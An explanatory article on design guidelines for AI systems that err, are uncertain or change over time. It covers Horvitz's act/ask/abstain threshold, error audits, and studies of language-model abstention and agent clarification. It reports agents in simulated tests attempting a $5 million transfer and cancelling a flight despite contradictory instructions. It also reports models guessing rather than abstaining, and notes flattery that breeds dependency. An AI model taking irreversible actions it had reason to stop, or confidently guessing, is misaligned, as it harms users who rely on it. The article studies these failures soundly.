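# Designing AI systems for errors, uncertainty and change over time

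## The design guidelines and the terms they use

Guidelines for human-AI interaction are short rules for how an AI system should behave towards its users, particularly when it makes a mistake, is unsure, or changes. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have proposed such rules since the 1990s. Microsoft, Google and Apple each published a set in 2019. IBM published one for generative AI in 2024, and a group at Carnegie Mellon University published one for AI agents in June 2026. A guideline in this sense is specific enough that an observer can tell whether a product follows it.

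When a message proposes a meeting, an email assistant might add it to the calendar and draft a reply. This works on most days. Then the assistant treats "we should get lunch sometime" as an invitation and blocks out Friday noon. A day later it misses a real request because the sender put the date in the middle of a long message about something else. A month later, after an update, it starts booking half-hour slots instead of full hours.

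Two well-known rules for designing ordinary software are to be consistent and to prevent errors. In a conventional calendar program, the same click always does the same thing, and the designer can disable the button that would book a meeting in the past. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) explained in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, the Microsoft set, why both rules are hard to follow in AI systems. These systems behave probabilistically, and their behaviour depends on details that users may not notice, such as a change in the light or the background noise. An autocomplete feature suggests different words after its makers update the language model, and a search engine gives two people different results for the same query. Errors are also common in any system that has to guess. The makers of the scheduling assistant can make wrong bookings rarer, but they cannot rule them out by disabling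 a button, so much of the guidance concerns what happens before and after a mistake.

Apple's *Defining the role of machine learning in your app* separates features that improve as a person uses them from features that improve only with a software release. Face ID is an example of the first kind, since it adapts as a person's face slowly changes, and object recognition in Photos is an example of the second. An email assistant may well improve in both ways. Its user then can't easily tell whether the half-hour slots came from the update or from what the assistant learned from last week's calendar.

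Systems that generate text or images also vary when nothing has changed. In *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, the IBM set, Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) use the term "generative variability" for outputs that differ in character or quality although the input stays the same. They ask whether a product breaks the consistency rule if each press of a "generate" button yields a new draft, and whether a draft that the user dislikes is even an error. These questions matter more for the calendar entry than for the assistant's draft reply, because the user can generate another reply.

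### Terms

The Friday lunch is a *false alarm*, because the assistant acted when it should not have. The overlooked request is a *miss*, because the assistant failed to act when it should have. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If the assistant acts on weaker evidence, it will overlook fewer meetings but invent more.

Some false alarms occur when a system is working as its makers intended. *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter by Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, gives the example of a friend's flight confirmation that creates an event in the user's calendar. The software read the email correctly, but the user did not want the entry. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the user expected, so a developer cannot work out the rate of false alarms from the model's accuracy alone.

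*Confidence* is the system's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right, say 80% that a given message proposes a meeting. The estimate helps only if it has good *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy: of all the messages that the assistant marks at 80%, about 80% should really propose a meeting. (Apple uses "calibration" for something else, the initial set-up in which a feature adjusts to its user.)

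*Appropriate reliance* means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong output, as when a user turns up for a Friday lunch that the system entered by mistake. Users can also rely on the system too little. If they check every entry against the original email, they save little work compared with making the entries by hand.

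*Repair* is what the user and the system do after an error to correct it, undo its effects and carry on. Deleting the Friday entry may be enough, but if the assistant has already written to a colleague to accept, the repair also includes a second email to correct the first.

The assistant becomes an *agent* when it takes several steps towards the user's goal, including actions that affect files, accounts or other people. For example, it might find a meeting slot, write to three colleagues, move a clashing appointment and book a room. *Autonomy* is how much an agent does between human interventions. Whoever deploys the system sets its autonomy, and the same model can wait for approval before every email or run unattended for a week.

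### How Microsoft arrived at 18 guidelines

Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft gathered 168 existing recommendations from guidance inside and outside the company, public articles and scholarly papers. Three members of the team grouped related recommendations into 35 concepts. The team then removed concepts that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human") or not particular to AI ("display output effectively"), leaving 20.

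Next, eleven team members tested the 20 candidate guidelines on real software. They chose 13 products and features and spent an hour looking for places where each one followed or broke a guideline. This was a variant of *heuristic evaluation*, in which a few trained evaluators check a product against a list of principles, but the aim here was to test the list. Two candidates, "informing the user when to take control" and "fallback to a human where appropriate", turned up so rarely that the team folded them into a broader guideline about what to do when in doubt. The team dropped another, "be especially conservative in the beginning", which they thought was important for the model but hard to observe in an interface.

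Each guideline has about three to ten words, starts with a verb and contains no conjunction, so that a designer can judge it as one thing. A single rule about invoking, correcting and dismissing the system therefore became three. After these merges, cuts and splits, there were 18 guidelines, and a trial with 49 practitioners led only to changes of wording. Eight of the 18 correspond to principles that Eric Horvitz, a co-author, had published in 1999 for software that shares the initiative with its user.

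The team grouped the guidelines by when they apply: initially, during interaction, when wrong, and over time. G3 to G6, the "during interaction" group, cover timing, relevance, social norms and social bias. The other fourteen directly concern errors, uncertainty and change.

| Stage | Guideline | What it could mean for the scheduling assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | G1: Make clear what the system can do | The first screen lists the jobs it handles: finding times, booking, replying |
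| Initially | G2: Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | A notice warns that it sometimes misreads informal messages |
| When wrong | G7: Support efficient invocation | The user can request a booking from a message that the assistant passed over |
| When wrong | G8: Support efficient dismissal | One tap clears an unwanted suggestion |
| When wrong | G9: Support efficient correction | The user changes the time or the guest list in place |
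| When wrong | G10: Scope services when in doubt | With two Sams in the address book, the assistant asks which one |
| When wrong | G11: Make clear why the system did what it did | The entry links to the sentence that triggered it |
| Over time | G12: Remember recent interactions | "Move it to Thursday" works straight after a booking |
| Over time | G13: Learn from user behavior | After several refusals of early meetings, it proposes later ones |
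| Over time | G14: Update and adapt cautiously | A new version keeps the user's usual meeting length |
| Over time | G15: Encourage granular feedback | The user can mark one particular suggestion as wrong |
| Over time | G16: Convey the consequences of user actions | After that mark, a note explains that fewer such suggestions will follow |
| Over time | G17: Provide global controls | One settings page governs which folders it reads and whether it may send mail |
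| Over time | G18: Notify users about changes | A message announces that it can now book rooms |

G7 belongs under "when wrong" because errors include misses. A user whose assistant has overlooked a meeting needs a quick way to call up the assistant, just as a user with a false alarm needs a quick way to dismiss it (G8). A harder problem is that some of the guidelines conflict. An assistant that learns from its user (G13) changes, and each change risks the disruption that G14 should limit. Apple's guidance similarly recommends learning from mistakes only when this improves the app, because the learning can make the app unpredictable.

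### The sets from Google, Apple and IBM

Researchers at Georgia Tech and the University of Konstanz compared the three companies' guidelines in *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020). They counted 18 guidelines from Microsoft, 113 from Google and 59 from Apple. The numbers differ so much partly because the companies were writing for different purposes.

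Microsoft organised its list around what the user goes through. Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) is a working manual for designers and product managers. Its six chapters, each with a worksheet, follow the development of a product from user needs and data collection onwards, so it also covers work that users never see, such as organising the labelling of training data. Apple announced its guidelines at its developer conference in June 2019 and divided them into inputs (feedback, calibration, corrections) and outputs (mistakes, multiple options, confidence, attribution, limitations). Apple gave no references or data, and Wright and colleagues interpret the guidelines as based on the company's own design experience.

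To compare emphasis, they calculated the share of each company's guidelines that fell under each heading. Google gave the most attention to the model and its training data, which Apple and Microsoft barely covered. Apple gave relatively more space to preventing errors, showing confidence and offering several options. Nearly 40% of Microsoft's 18 guidelines, or about seven, concerned mental models, meaning the user's understanding of how the system works. The measure is crude, since moving two of Microsoft's guidelines to another heading would shift its figure by 11 percentage points. Still, the broad contrast fits how each company developed its guidelines.

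All three have kept their 2019 material in use and built on it. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* still has the same 18 guidelines, now with a workbook for choosing among them and a library of design patterns. Each pattern is numbered after its guideline. *Pattern 9A*, for example, belongs to G9 and is about letting users switch a classification.

Google PAIR revised the Guidebook in May 2021 and added its own patterns. In *The rulebook for designing AI experiences*, a designer's comparison of the Microsoft, Google and IBM guidelines, Czerna (2026) reports that traffic to the Guidebook rose by 560% between February and August 2023, as generative AI products multiplied. At its 2024 developer conference, Google presented a newly updated Guidebook as advice for generative products in a session called *People-centered AI*. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR*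 (2025), an entry in an online collection of design rules, reproduces five principles from the Guidebook. One is to design for the right level of user autonomy, which here means how much the user controls and how much they delegate.

Apple has changed its guidance the most. *What’s new* (2026), the log of Apple's design guidance, records a new page on generative AI in June 2025. A year later, Apple added advice to that page on letting people refine results and on giving feedback while the system generates content. On the same day, it made only minor clarifications to the machine-learning page.

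Weisz and colleagues at IBM argued that additions of this kind would not be enough, because the earlier sets were written for AI that sorts things into classes, such as spam or not spam, while generative AI produces something new. In their view, G11 matters less to someone who wants a good picture and does not care how the model arrived at it, and G1 is hard to follow when even a model's makers cannot list everything it can do. Three of their six principles reinterpret older concerns: design responsibly, design for mental models, and design for appropriate trust and reliance. The other three are specific to generative systems: design for variability, for co-creation (the user steers the output as it takes shape) and for imperfection (the output may look plausible but be wrong).

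They went too far in writing that false positives and false negatives, the technical names for false alarms and misses, have no meaning in generative uses. The terms don't apply to generating a picture, but an assistant that writes a reply has first decided that the message needed one, and that decision can be a false alarm. Most products that act on a user's behalf now combine both kinds of AI, so their designers need both kinds of rule.

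Czerna lists the concerns that the Microsoft, Google and IBM guidelines share: openness about what the system can and cannot do, user control and correction, feedback that improves the system, and some form of graceful failure. Czerna also reports thin coverage of fairness and social well-being. The companies worked less independently than Czerna assumes in treating their agreement as a sign of robust foundations. Microsoft's 168 candidate guidelines included guidance from other companies, and IBM's team referred to both earlier sets while writing. The agreement is good evidence of what experienced designers believe, but it doesn't show whether following the guidelines helps users.

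### What the 2026 agent principles add

In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) objected that earlier guidance was written for bounded tasks such as search and recommendation. In April 2026 they searched the ACM Digital Library, a major archive of computing research, for work published since 2019, and selected 106 papers from the results. They identified recurring themes, checked them against Horvitz's principles and the Microsoft set, and produced 14 principles in the same four stages. This narrow search covered only papers with "human-agent", or both "agent" and "design", in the title, so it missed much of the research on "assistants" and "chatbots". Negotiation was the most common domain, with 14 papers, though it is hardly typical of what people now use agents for.

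Many of the principles apply ideas from the 2019 guidelines to agents. "Set accurate expectations", for instance, covers the same points as G1 and G2. Three principles go further than any of the 18 guidelines.

One of these principles is *shared control*. Under G17 the user fixes the settings in advance, and under G9 the user corrects the result afterwards. Zhu and colleagues want control to pass back and forth during the task, depending on its phase and risk, and the user to be able to override the agent at any point. Their principle gives full weight to the rules about taking control and falling back to a human, which Microsoft's team had folded into G10. This makes sense because handing over control matters little for a music recommender but a lot for an agent that is halfway through rearranging four people's week. The evidence includes a study in which giving agents more autonomy in morally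 significant decisions lowered people's trust and their sense of control. One objection is that constant human involvement makes agents slower. Zhu and colleagues reply that the right amount of autonomy depends on the situation, and that being able to hand over control is part of what makes an agent useful. The reply is fair, but involving the user still takes time. A request for approval is also an interruption, and another of their principles is to keep non-urgent interruptions to a minimum because users tolerate them badly.

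*Prevention of unhealthy dependency* has no counterpart in the Microsoft set. Unhealthy dependency differs from over-reliance, because a person can come to depend on a system that is always right. The principle is to remove unnecessary features that encourage dependence, such as flattery, exaggerated claims and unclear boundaries, and to protect the user's own competence. The concern is greatest for companion products. In one of the studies behind the principle, people valued an emotional connection with an agent but also feared relying on it too much and withdrawing from others. If anything, G12 and G13 encourage dependence, because a system that remembers and adapts is harder to leave.

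*Shared repair* means the agent and the user divide the work of recovering from a breakdown. It has the weakest support of the three. Zhu and colleagues derive it mainly from one 2022 study, in which Mina Foosherian and co-workers compared three ways of dealing with a conversational agent that does not understand a user's phrasing: the agent learns the user's phrasing, the user learns the agent's, or each learns some of the other's. People liked the shared arrangement best and adapting by themselves least. This finding concerns users' preferences, and a difficulty that present-day language models seldom have.

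Zhu and colleagues anticipate the general form of this objection, that much of their evidence comes from older, scripted agents. They answer that the principles reflect the structure of the relationship between person and agent, whatever the technology. This answer is doubtful for phrasing but more convincing for the errors that agents make now. When the assistant has invited the wrong Sam, only the user knows which Sam they meant, and the assistant has the record of what it sent and to whom, so neither can correct the mistake efficiently alone.

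## Listing likely errors and deciding when to act, ask or hold back

A team can foresee many of the scheduling assistant's mistakes before building a working version. Email often contains casual remarks that look like invitations, dates buried in long messages, and contacts who share a first name, any of which could mislead the assistant. The team first has to list the likely errors and plan a response to each, then decide how sure the assistant must be before it books a meeting and when it should ask the user instead.

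### The error audit

Google PAIR's worksheet on errors sets aside about an hour for an *error audit*, in which the leads of the different disciplines list the errors that users could meet. For each one they record what the user sees (with a screenshot or log if a prototype exists), which users it affects, and whether the stakes are low or high. They then decide what type of error it is, trace its source and write down a planned response. For the scheduling assistant, the audit might begin like this:

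| Error | Who notices | Stakes | Type | Likely source | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lunch sometime" becomes a Friday booking | The user, on seeing Friday noon blocked | Low | Context | The model gave a casual phrase too much weight | Ask before booking when the message names no date |
| A request in a long message goes unbooked | Nobody, until the sender complains | High if the sender is a client | Background | The training data had few long messages | Check a weekly sample of messages that the assistant passed over |
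| An invitation sent as a picture gets no response | The user | Low | System limitation | The model cannot read images | Explain the limit and offer manual entry |
| The assistant and a travel app both enter the same flight | The user, on getting two alerts | Low | Context | Neither system has priority | Let the user choose which one handles travel |

The unwanted calendar entry from a friend's flight confirmation is a *context error*, in which the software works as intended but acts on a wrong assumption or without explanation. Google PAIR also gives the example of a travel app that recommends "fun vacation activities" to someone who has booked a trip to Houston for a family funeral. The recommendations may be excellent, so a test of their quality would not reveal the problem. The team can change what the system does or what users expect of it, depending on how frequent and severe such errors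 are.

A *system limitation* means that the system cannot give the right answer, or any answer. An app that identifies animals will find no match for a species missing from its training data. That result is technically correct, but it looks like a failure to the user. Users' expectations also change over time. A new user of a music service may ignore an irrelevant song, while someone who has spent a year marking favourites will see it as an error. A team should therefore repeat the audit as its users gain experience.

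The overlooked request in the table is a *background error*, which neither the user nor the system notices. Misses are often background errors because users can see an unwanted calendar entry but not the absence of a wanted one. Complaints will therefore over-represent false alarms, and a team that tunes the assistant by complaints alone will make it act less and less often while misses accumulate unnoticed. Google recommends separate quality testing, which here could mean reading volunteers' messages to find requests the assistant ignored.

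The worksheet has questions for tracing each error to its source. Some concern input, such as whether the user expected the system to correct a typing mistake, whether a change broke a habit, or whether the model gave one action too much weight, as when a music app keeps recommending an artist after a single search. Others concern relevance, such as whether data is missing or noisy. Others concern conflicts between connected systems, such as a thermostat and an energy meter that send each other contradictory signals. The best response depends on the source. If poor labels in the training data make a plant app identify strawberries as raspberries, users can help by correcting the label. If a redesign has moved a folder that people open without looking, corrections won't help much, and it is better to confine the unpredictable output to one area of the screen.

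To plan a response to an error, the team writes down why the user considers it an error, whether to address it with feedback, user control or something else, and how the user can get from the error to a finished task. The team also notes what the model's makers could learn from the error. It spends another half hour on monitoring, choosing a method (such as customer-service reports, surveys or diary studies) and deciding how often to review the results.

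The worksheet records stakes but needs a field for frequency too, because a trivial error every morning can do more harm to a product than a serious one every five years. The accompanying chapter lists conditions that make errors riskier, including novice users, divided attention, low system confidence and tasks with few acceptable outcomes. A team could use that list to fill an extra column.

A blank form also depends on which errors the people filling it in can imagine. For *Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook* (2021), Hong, Fourney and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners working on language products at a large technology company. Teams often built no prototypes, or prototyped only idealised scenarios, because they had tight timelines and lacked tools. In response, Hong and colleagues built the AI Playbook, an interactive tool that Microsoft now offers as the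 HAX Playbook. A team answers a few questions about its planned system, and the tool generates likely scenarios of success and failure. Microsoft's *New toolkit aims to help teams create responsible human-AI experiences* gives a transcription error and a false positive as examples of failures.

According to Microsoft's *HAX Playbook*, some kinds of failure are foreseeable because every model simplifies the world. The tool therefore includes advice on simulating a system's behaviour cheaply, so that users can try out its failures before it is built. The team can also export these failure scenarios to its project tracker. Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story* reports a large part of the motivation, which was that teams often caught interaction problems late in development, when they cost more to fix.

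Hong and colleagues found that the Playbook could encourage teams to give failures as much priority as ideal scenarios, and could give designers, data scientists and engineers a common way to describe failures. These findings concern planning and don't establish that the resulting products fail less often. The tool dates from 2021 and covers conversational agents and text prediction, so a team building on a current language model should check that its list of likely errors includes confidently invented facts. The Playbook and Google's worksheet work well together because the first can supply the scenarios and the second can organise the response.

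### Horvitz's rule for acting

Google PAIR illustrates the choice between asking and acting with an app for runners. When the user is in position for a scheduled run, the recommended version offers to start the timer, while the discouraged version starts it without asking. Google advises against acting on assumptions, but this is too strict as a general rule. Every automatic action rests on an assumption about what the user wants, and the user can stop a needless timer with one tap. Whether to act or ask should depend on how likely the assumption is to be right and what happens if it is wrong.

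Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), turned this decision into a calculation for LookOut, a scheduling assistant that ran on top of Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability *p* that the user would want to schedule something or look at the calendar. The classifier's initial training set was about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If LookOut acted, it searched the message for a date and time and opened a filled-in appointment for the user to edit.

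There are four possible outcomes, since the user either wants the action or does not, and the system either acts or does nothing. Each has a *utility*, a number for how good the outcome is for the user. The expected utility of each choice is the average over the two cases, weighted by their probabilities:

Act: *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

Do nothing: *p* × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(nothing, unwanted)

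The system should act when the first sum is larger. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold *p\**, at which acting and doing nothing are equally good:

*p\** = F / (F + M)

F is the utility lost through a false alarm, u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). M is the utility lost through a miss, u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and it rises as false alarms become worse relative to misses.

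The following utilities for the scheduling assistant are invented, and the row for asking comes into play below.

| | User wants the meeting | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act (book it) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A false alarm has a loss of 1.0 and a miss has a loss of 0.6, so the threshold for acting is 1.0 / 1.6, or about 0.63. Horvitz says the threshold changes with the situation. It rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted pop-up is more disruptive, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because a miss is worse. A bigger screen can also lower it, because an unwanted window hides less of what the user was reading.

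### Asking as a third option

LookOut could also ask whether the user wanted help. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted booking, but if the user does want the meeting, asking is worse than booking it. The invented utilities reflect this, giving expected utilities of *p* for acting, 0.7 + 0.1*p* for asking and 1 − 0.6*p* for doing nothing.

Asking is better than doing nothing when 0.7 + 0.1*p* exceeds 1 − 0.6*p*, which happens when *p* is above 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Acting is better than asking when *p* is above 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. So the assistant does nothing when *p* is below 0.43, asks when it is between 0.43 and 0.78, and acts when it is above 0.78.

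| Message | *p* | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newsletter mentions a conference | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.30 | Do nothing |
| "We should get lunch sometime, maybe Friday" | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.60 | Ask |
| "Can you meet on Tuesday at 3?" | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.90 | Act |

Suppose that booking the meeting also requires a non-refundable deposit for a room. A wrong action cannot be undone, and its utility falls from 0 to −4. (Horvitz used a scale from zero to one, but stretching or shifting the whole scale does not change the thresholds.) The expected utility of acting becomes 5*p* − 4, which exceeds that of asking only when *p* is above 4.7/4.9, or 0.96. The assistant would have booked the Tuesday meeting without asking in the first case, but in this one it should ask. The lower threshold stays at 0.43 because it compares asking with doing nothing, neither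 of which requires a deposit.

LookOut had default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. This makes it an unusually complete example of G10, the guideline to scope services when in doubt, because the system estimated its uncertainty, had a rule for what to do about it, and let users adjust that rule.

### Answering and abstaining in language models

A language model faces the same choice when it can either answer a question or say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests encourage models to answer. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

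The 2025 paper proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. This matches Horvitz's threshold, F / (F + M), which equals *t* when the loss from a false alarm (F) is *t*/(1 − *t*) and the loss from a miss (M) is 1. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (misprinted as 2 in the paper) and 9 points at 0.9. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are avoidable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

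In practice, models abstain too little. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

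The same experiment tested a simple remedy in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its score with a stated penalty of 1 point per error rose from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer choosing between the two versions by accuracy would therefore have rejected the one that scored better under the penalty.

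A model needs more than a statement of the rule to follow it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same scoring on a different scale (at a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and an error loses 0.85). It notes that this incentive does not ensure that a model knows its own chance of success. A model also may not apply the threshold to the estimate it has. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models' stated confidence stayed the same as the penalty for errors rose, as it should, since the penalty does not affect whether an answer is true. But the models also kept answering, and their average score turned sharply negative on two sets of very hard questions.

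*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the threshold on abstention from the effect of the prompt's wording. The main tests covered twelve saved versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold perfectly and 0 means ignoring it.

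These are small models, and the frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' test did respond to the threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also concluded that confidence affects whether larger models abstain. In that study, models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then saw the same questions again with the option to abstain, and the analysis related abstention to confidence while controlling for each question's difficulty. Even if models act on confidence, their threshold can still be badly placed. Moon cites work by Kumaran and co-workers in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although the instructed threshold was only 10%.

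A designer can avoid much of this by taking the threshold out of the prompt. In Moon's version, the model answers a question, then judges in a fresh chat whether that answer is correct. The system converts the result into a probability using questions with known answers, and ordinary code compares that probability with *t*. LookOut worked the same way, but with a classifier instead of a language model. Moon's system answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. It clearly outscored the models that had the "I abstain" line at 0.5, but there was no clear difference at 0.75. When Moon calibrated it on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, it answered 29% of the new questions at 0.75 and did worse than if it had never answered. A company that adopts this method has to calibrate it on the kind of requests its own users make, and recalibrate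 it when those requests change.

### Clarifying questions and agents that should stop

An agent often has to decide whether to ask about a missing detail. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that leading agents could complete, removed details such as which file to use, and let the agents ask a simulated user questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had completed all of the original tasks involving software tools. On 100 versions with details removed, it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% without asking and on 78% when it could ask.

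Models differed greatly in how often they asked. GPT-5.2 asked the user questions in 97% of its runs on these tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and improved from 69% to 91%. Frequent asking was not always necessary, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 79% on the coding tasks while asking in only 11% of runs, and its questions did not improve its result. Vague wording could cause more trouble than missing information, because a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong guess, as "lunch sometime" does with the scheduling assistant.

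The simulated user always knew the missing detail, but real users may not. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 700 incomplete software-engineering tasks to study which missing information affects success and what makes a question answerable. The utility of 0.8 for asking in the example above assumes that the user can answer at once, as with "Which Sam?"

Prompting seems to be a poor way to teach models to ask good questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models they had only prompted either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer. A separate reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which discourages the model from asking when it could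 have answered. A test also needs to discourage both needless questions and failures to ask for help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites HiL-Bench, which penalises both.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can judge when to act and when to hold back, using 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the agent has everything it needs. The other version has one change, such as a contradictory instruction or a broken tool, that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent passes only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models did the right thing in 80.6% of the cases where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back.

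Claude Opus 4.7 came within 0.1 points of the top score with a different pattern of results. It held back correctly in 79.0% of cases, against 65.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but acted correctly in only 76.5%, against 90.5% for Gemini. In Horvitz's terms, it behaved like a system with a higher threshold for acting. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful each kind of error is, so it can't be determined from the combined score.

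Under Horvitz's rule, an agent should be more careful before an action that changes something than before one that only produces a report. Liu and colleagues found no such difference. The models held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of tasks that only produced a report. In one simulated case, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the account balance was too low. In another, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the reason to stop emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's output.

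These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Claude and Gemini models had improved at holding back from one generation to the next, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become worse at it while getting better at acting, so general progress does not guarantee that a model gets better at holding back. The flight case also shows a limit of applying the rule to one action at a time. Looking up the new flight first would have removed the uncertainty without doing any harm. Designers can require agents to make such checks before any irreversible action, and can have the software require the user's approval for these actions, however confident the model is.

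### Uncertain probabilities, unknown costs and interruptions

The rule needs a calibrated probability. Suppose the assistant estimates 0.9 for messages where the true figure is 0.6. It will book the meeting, for an expected utility of 0.60, when asking would have given 0.76, which is a tolerable loss. With the non-refundable deposit, an estimate of 0.97 where the truth is 0.85 leads the assistant to book for an expected utility of 0.25, when asking would have given 0.79. Small errors close to a threshold do little harm when a wrong action has minor consequences, because the options on either side are then almost equally good. Where a wrong action is permanent, the assistant should ask every time until the team has records showing that its highest estimates are accurate.

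The utilities are harder to estimate than the probability. Nobody knows the utility of a missed lunch, and it differs between users. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that for language models, too, the right penalty depends on the application and the user, and that people rarely state a confidence threshold in real requests. Horvitz suggested that designers or users can set thresholds directly, without specifying utilities. They can then use the formula to check their choice. In a system that cannot ask, a threshold of 0.9 implies that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. A team that finds this absurd for calendar entries should lower the threshold, using the stakes recorded in the error audit as a starting point.

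Whether the assistant should ask a question also depends on how disruptive the interruption would be. If the user is busy and both utilities for asking fall by 0.15, to 0.65 and 0.55, asking is never the best choice for an ordinary booking. The assistant should go back to the single threshold of 0.63 and either act or keep quiet. For the booking with the deposit, asking is still best between 0.64 and 0.93. So when the user is busy, the assistant should drop questions about minor, reversible actions and keep those about permanent ones.

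Pu and colleagues found that an agent can adjust in roughly this way when the prompt describes the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when told that a supervisor was sitting beside it waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. Its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 percentage points with the supervisor and by 16.7 with the executive. Each additional question asked of the supervisor therefore added about half as much improvement, on average, as each question asked of the executive. It is unclear whether the additional questions were worth asking, because the experiment did not measure how much an interruption burdens a real person.

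Better timing can make these interruptions less disruptive. Horvitz recorded how long people spent on a message before they turned to scheduling. The delay grew with the length of the message before levelling off, so he set LookOut's waiting time to follow the same pattern. If the user ignored its question, LookOut withdrew it after a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help.

The assistant can also spare the user a question by doing part of the job without asking. For example, it could pencil in a tentative entry that the user can confirm or ignore. If this has a utility of 0.9 when the user wants the meeting and 0.6 when they do not, it is the best choice when the probability that they want the meeting is between 0.50 and 0.86. Asking remains worthwhile only between 0.43 and 0.50. Similarly, when LookOut could not work out a specific time from a message, it opened the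 calendar at the most likely day, week or month and left the user to choose the hour.

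## Setting expectations in first use

People who install the scheduling assistant have not seen its error audit. They may stop checking the calendar if they expect flawless bookings, or uninstall the assistant after its first made-up lunch appointment if they expect very little. A new user needs to learn which jobs the assistant does (G1), how often it gets them wrong (G2), what role it has, and whether it will change with use.

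Products tend to give users a clearer idea of what they do than of how well they do it. When 49 practitioners checked 20 popular products for Amershi and colleagues, G1, on what a system can do, was one of the most widely followed guidelines. But they found more violations than applications of G2, on how well the system does it. One navigation app gave no indication of how accurate its arrival times were. Users of an email product, by contrast, could learn from its help page that the filter for important mail would start working at once, make mistakes and improve as they corrected it. The two guidelines began as a single draft rule, "set appropriate expectations", and five of eleven experts still found the final versions hard to tell apart. A team can easily list its product's features and believe that it has covered both guidelines.

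Zhu and colleagues recommend establishing at the outset whether an agent is, for example, a task assistant or a companion. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports one reason to do so, from a study of people who used language models for mental-health support. Before ChatGPT first refused a topic, some participants had come to think of it as a friend with whom they could discuss anything, partly because of what their peers told them. Both the users and the mental-health professionals in the study wanted such limits disclosed before any refusal. The scheduling assistant's role is simpler, but its user still needs to know whether it will write to other people.

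The figures in these sample wordings are invented:

| What the user must learn | Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | "Your smart helper for a better workday" | "Finds meeting requests in your email and offers to book them. Cannot read pictures." |
| How often it errs | "AI can make mistakes" | "Finds about 9 in 10 requests. About 2 in 10 suggestions are not real requests." |
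| What role it has | "Your new partner at work" | "Suggests bookings. Nothing goes out in your name until you confirm it." |
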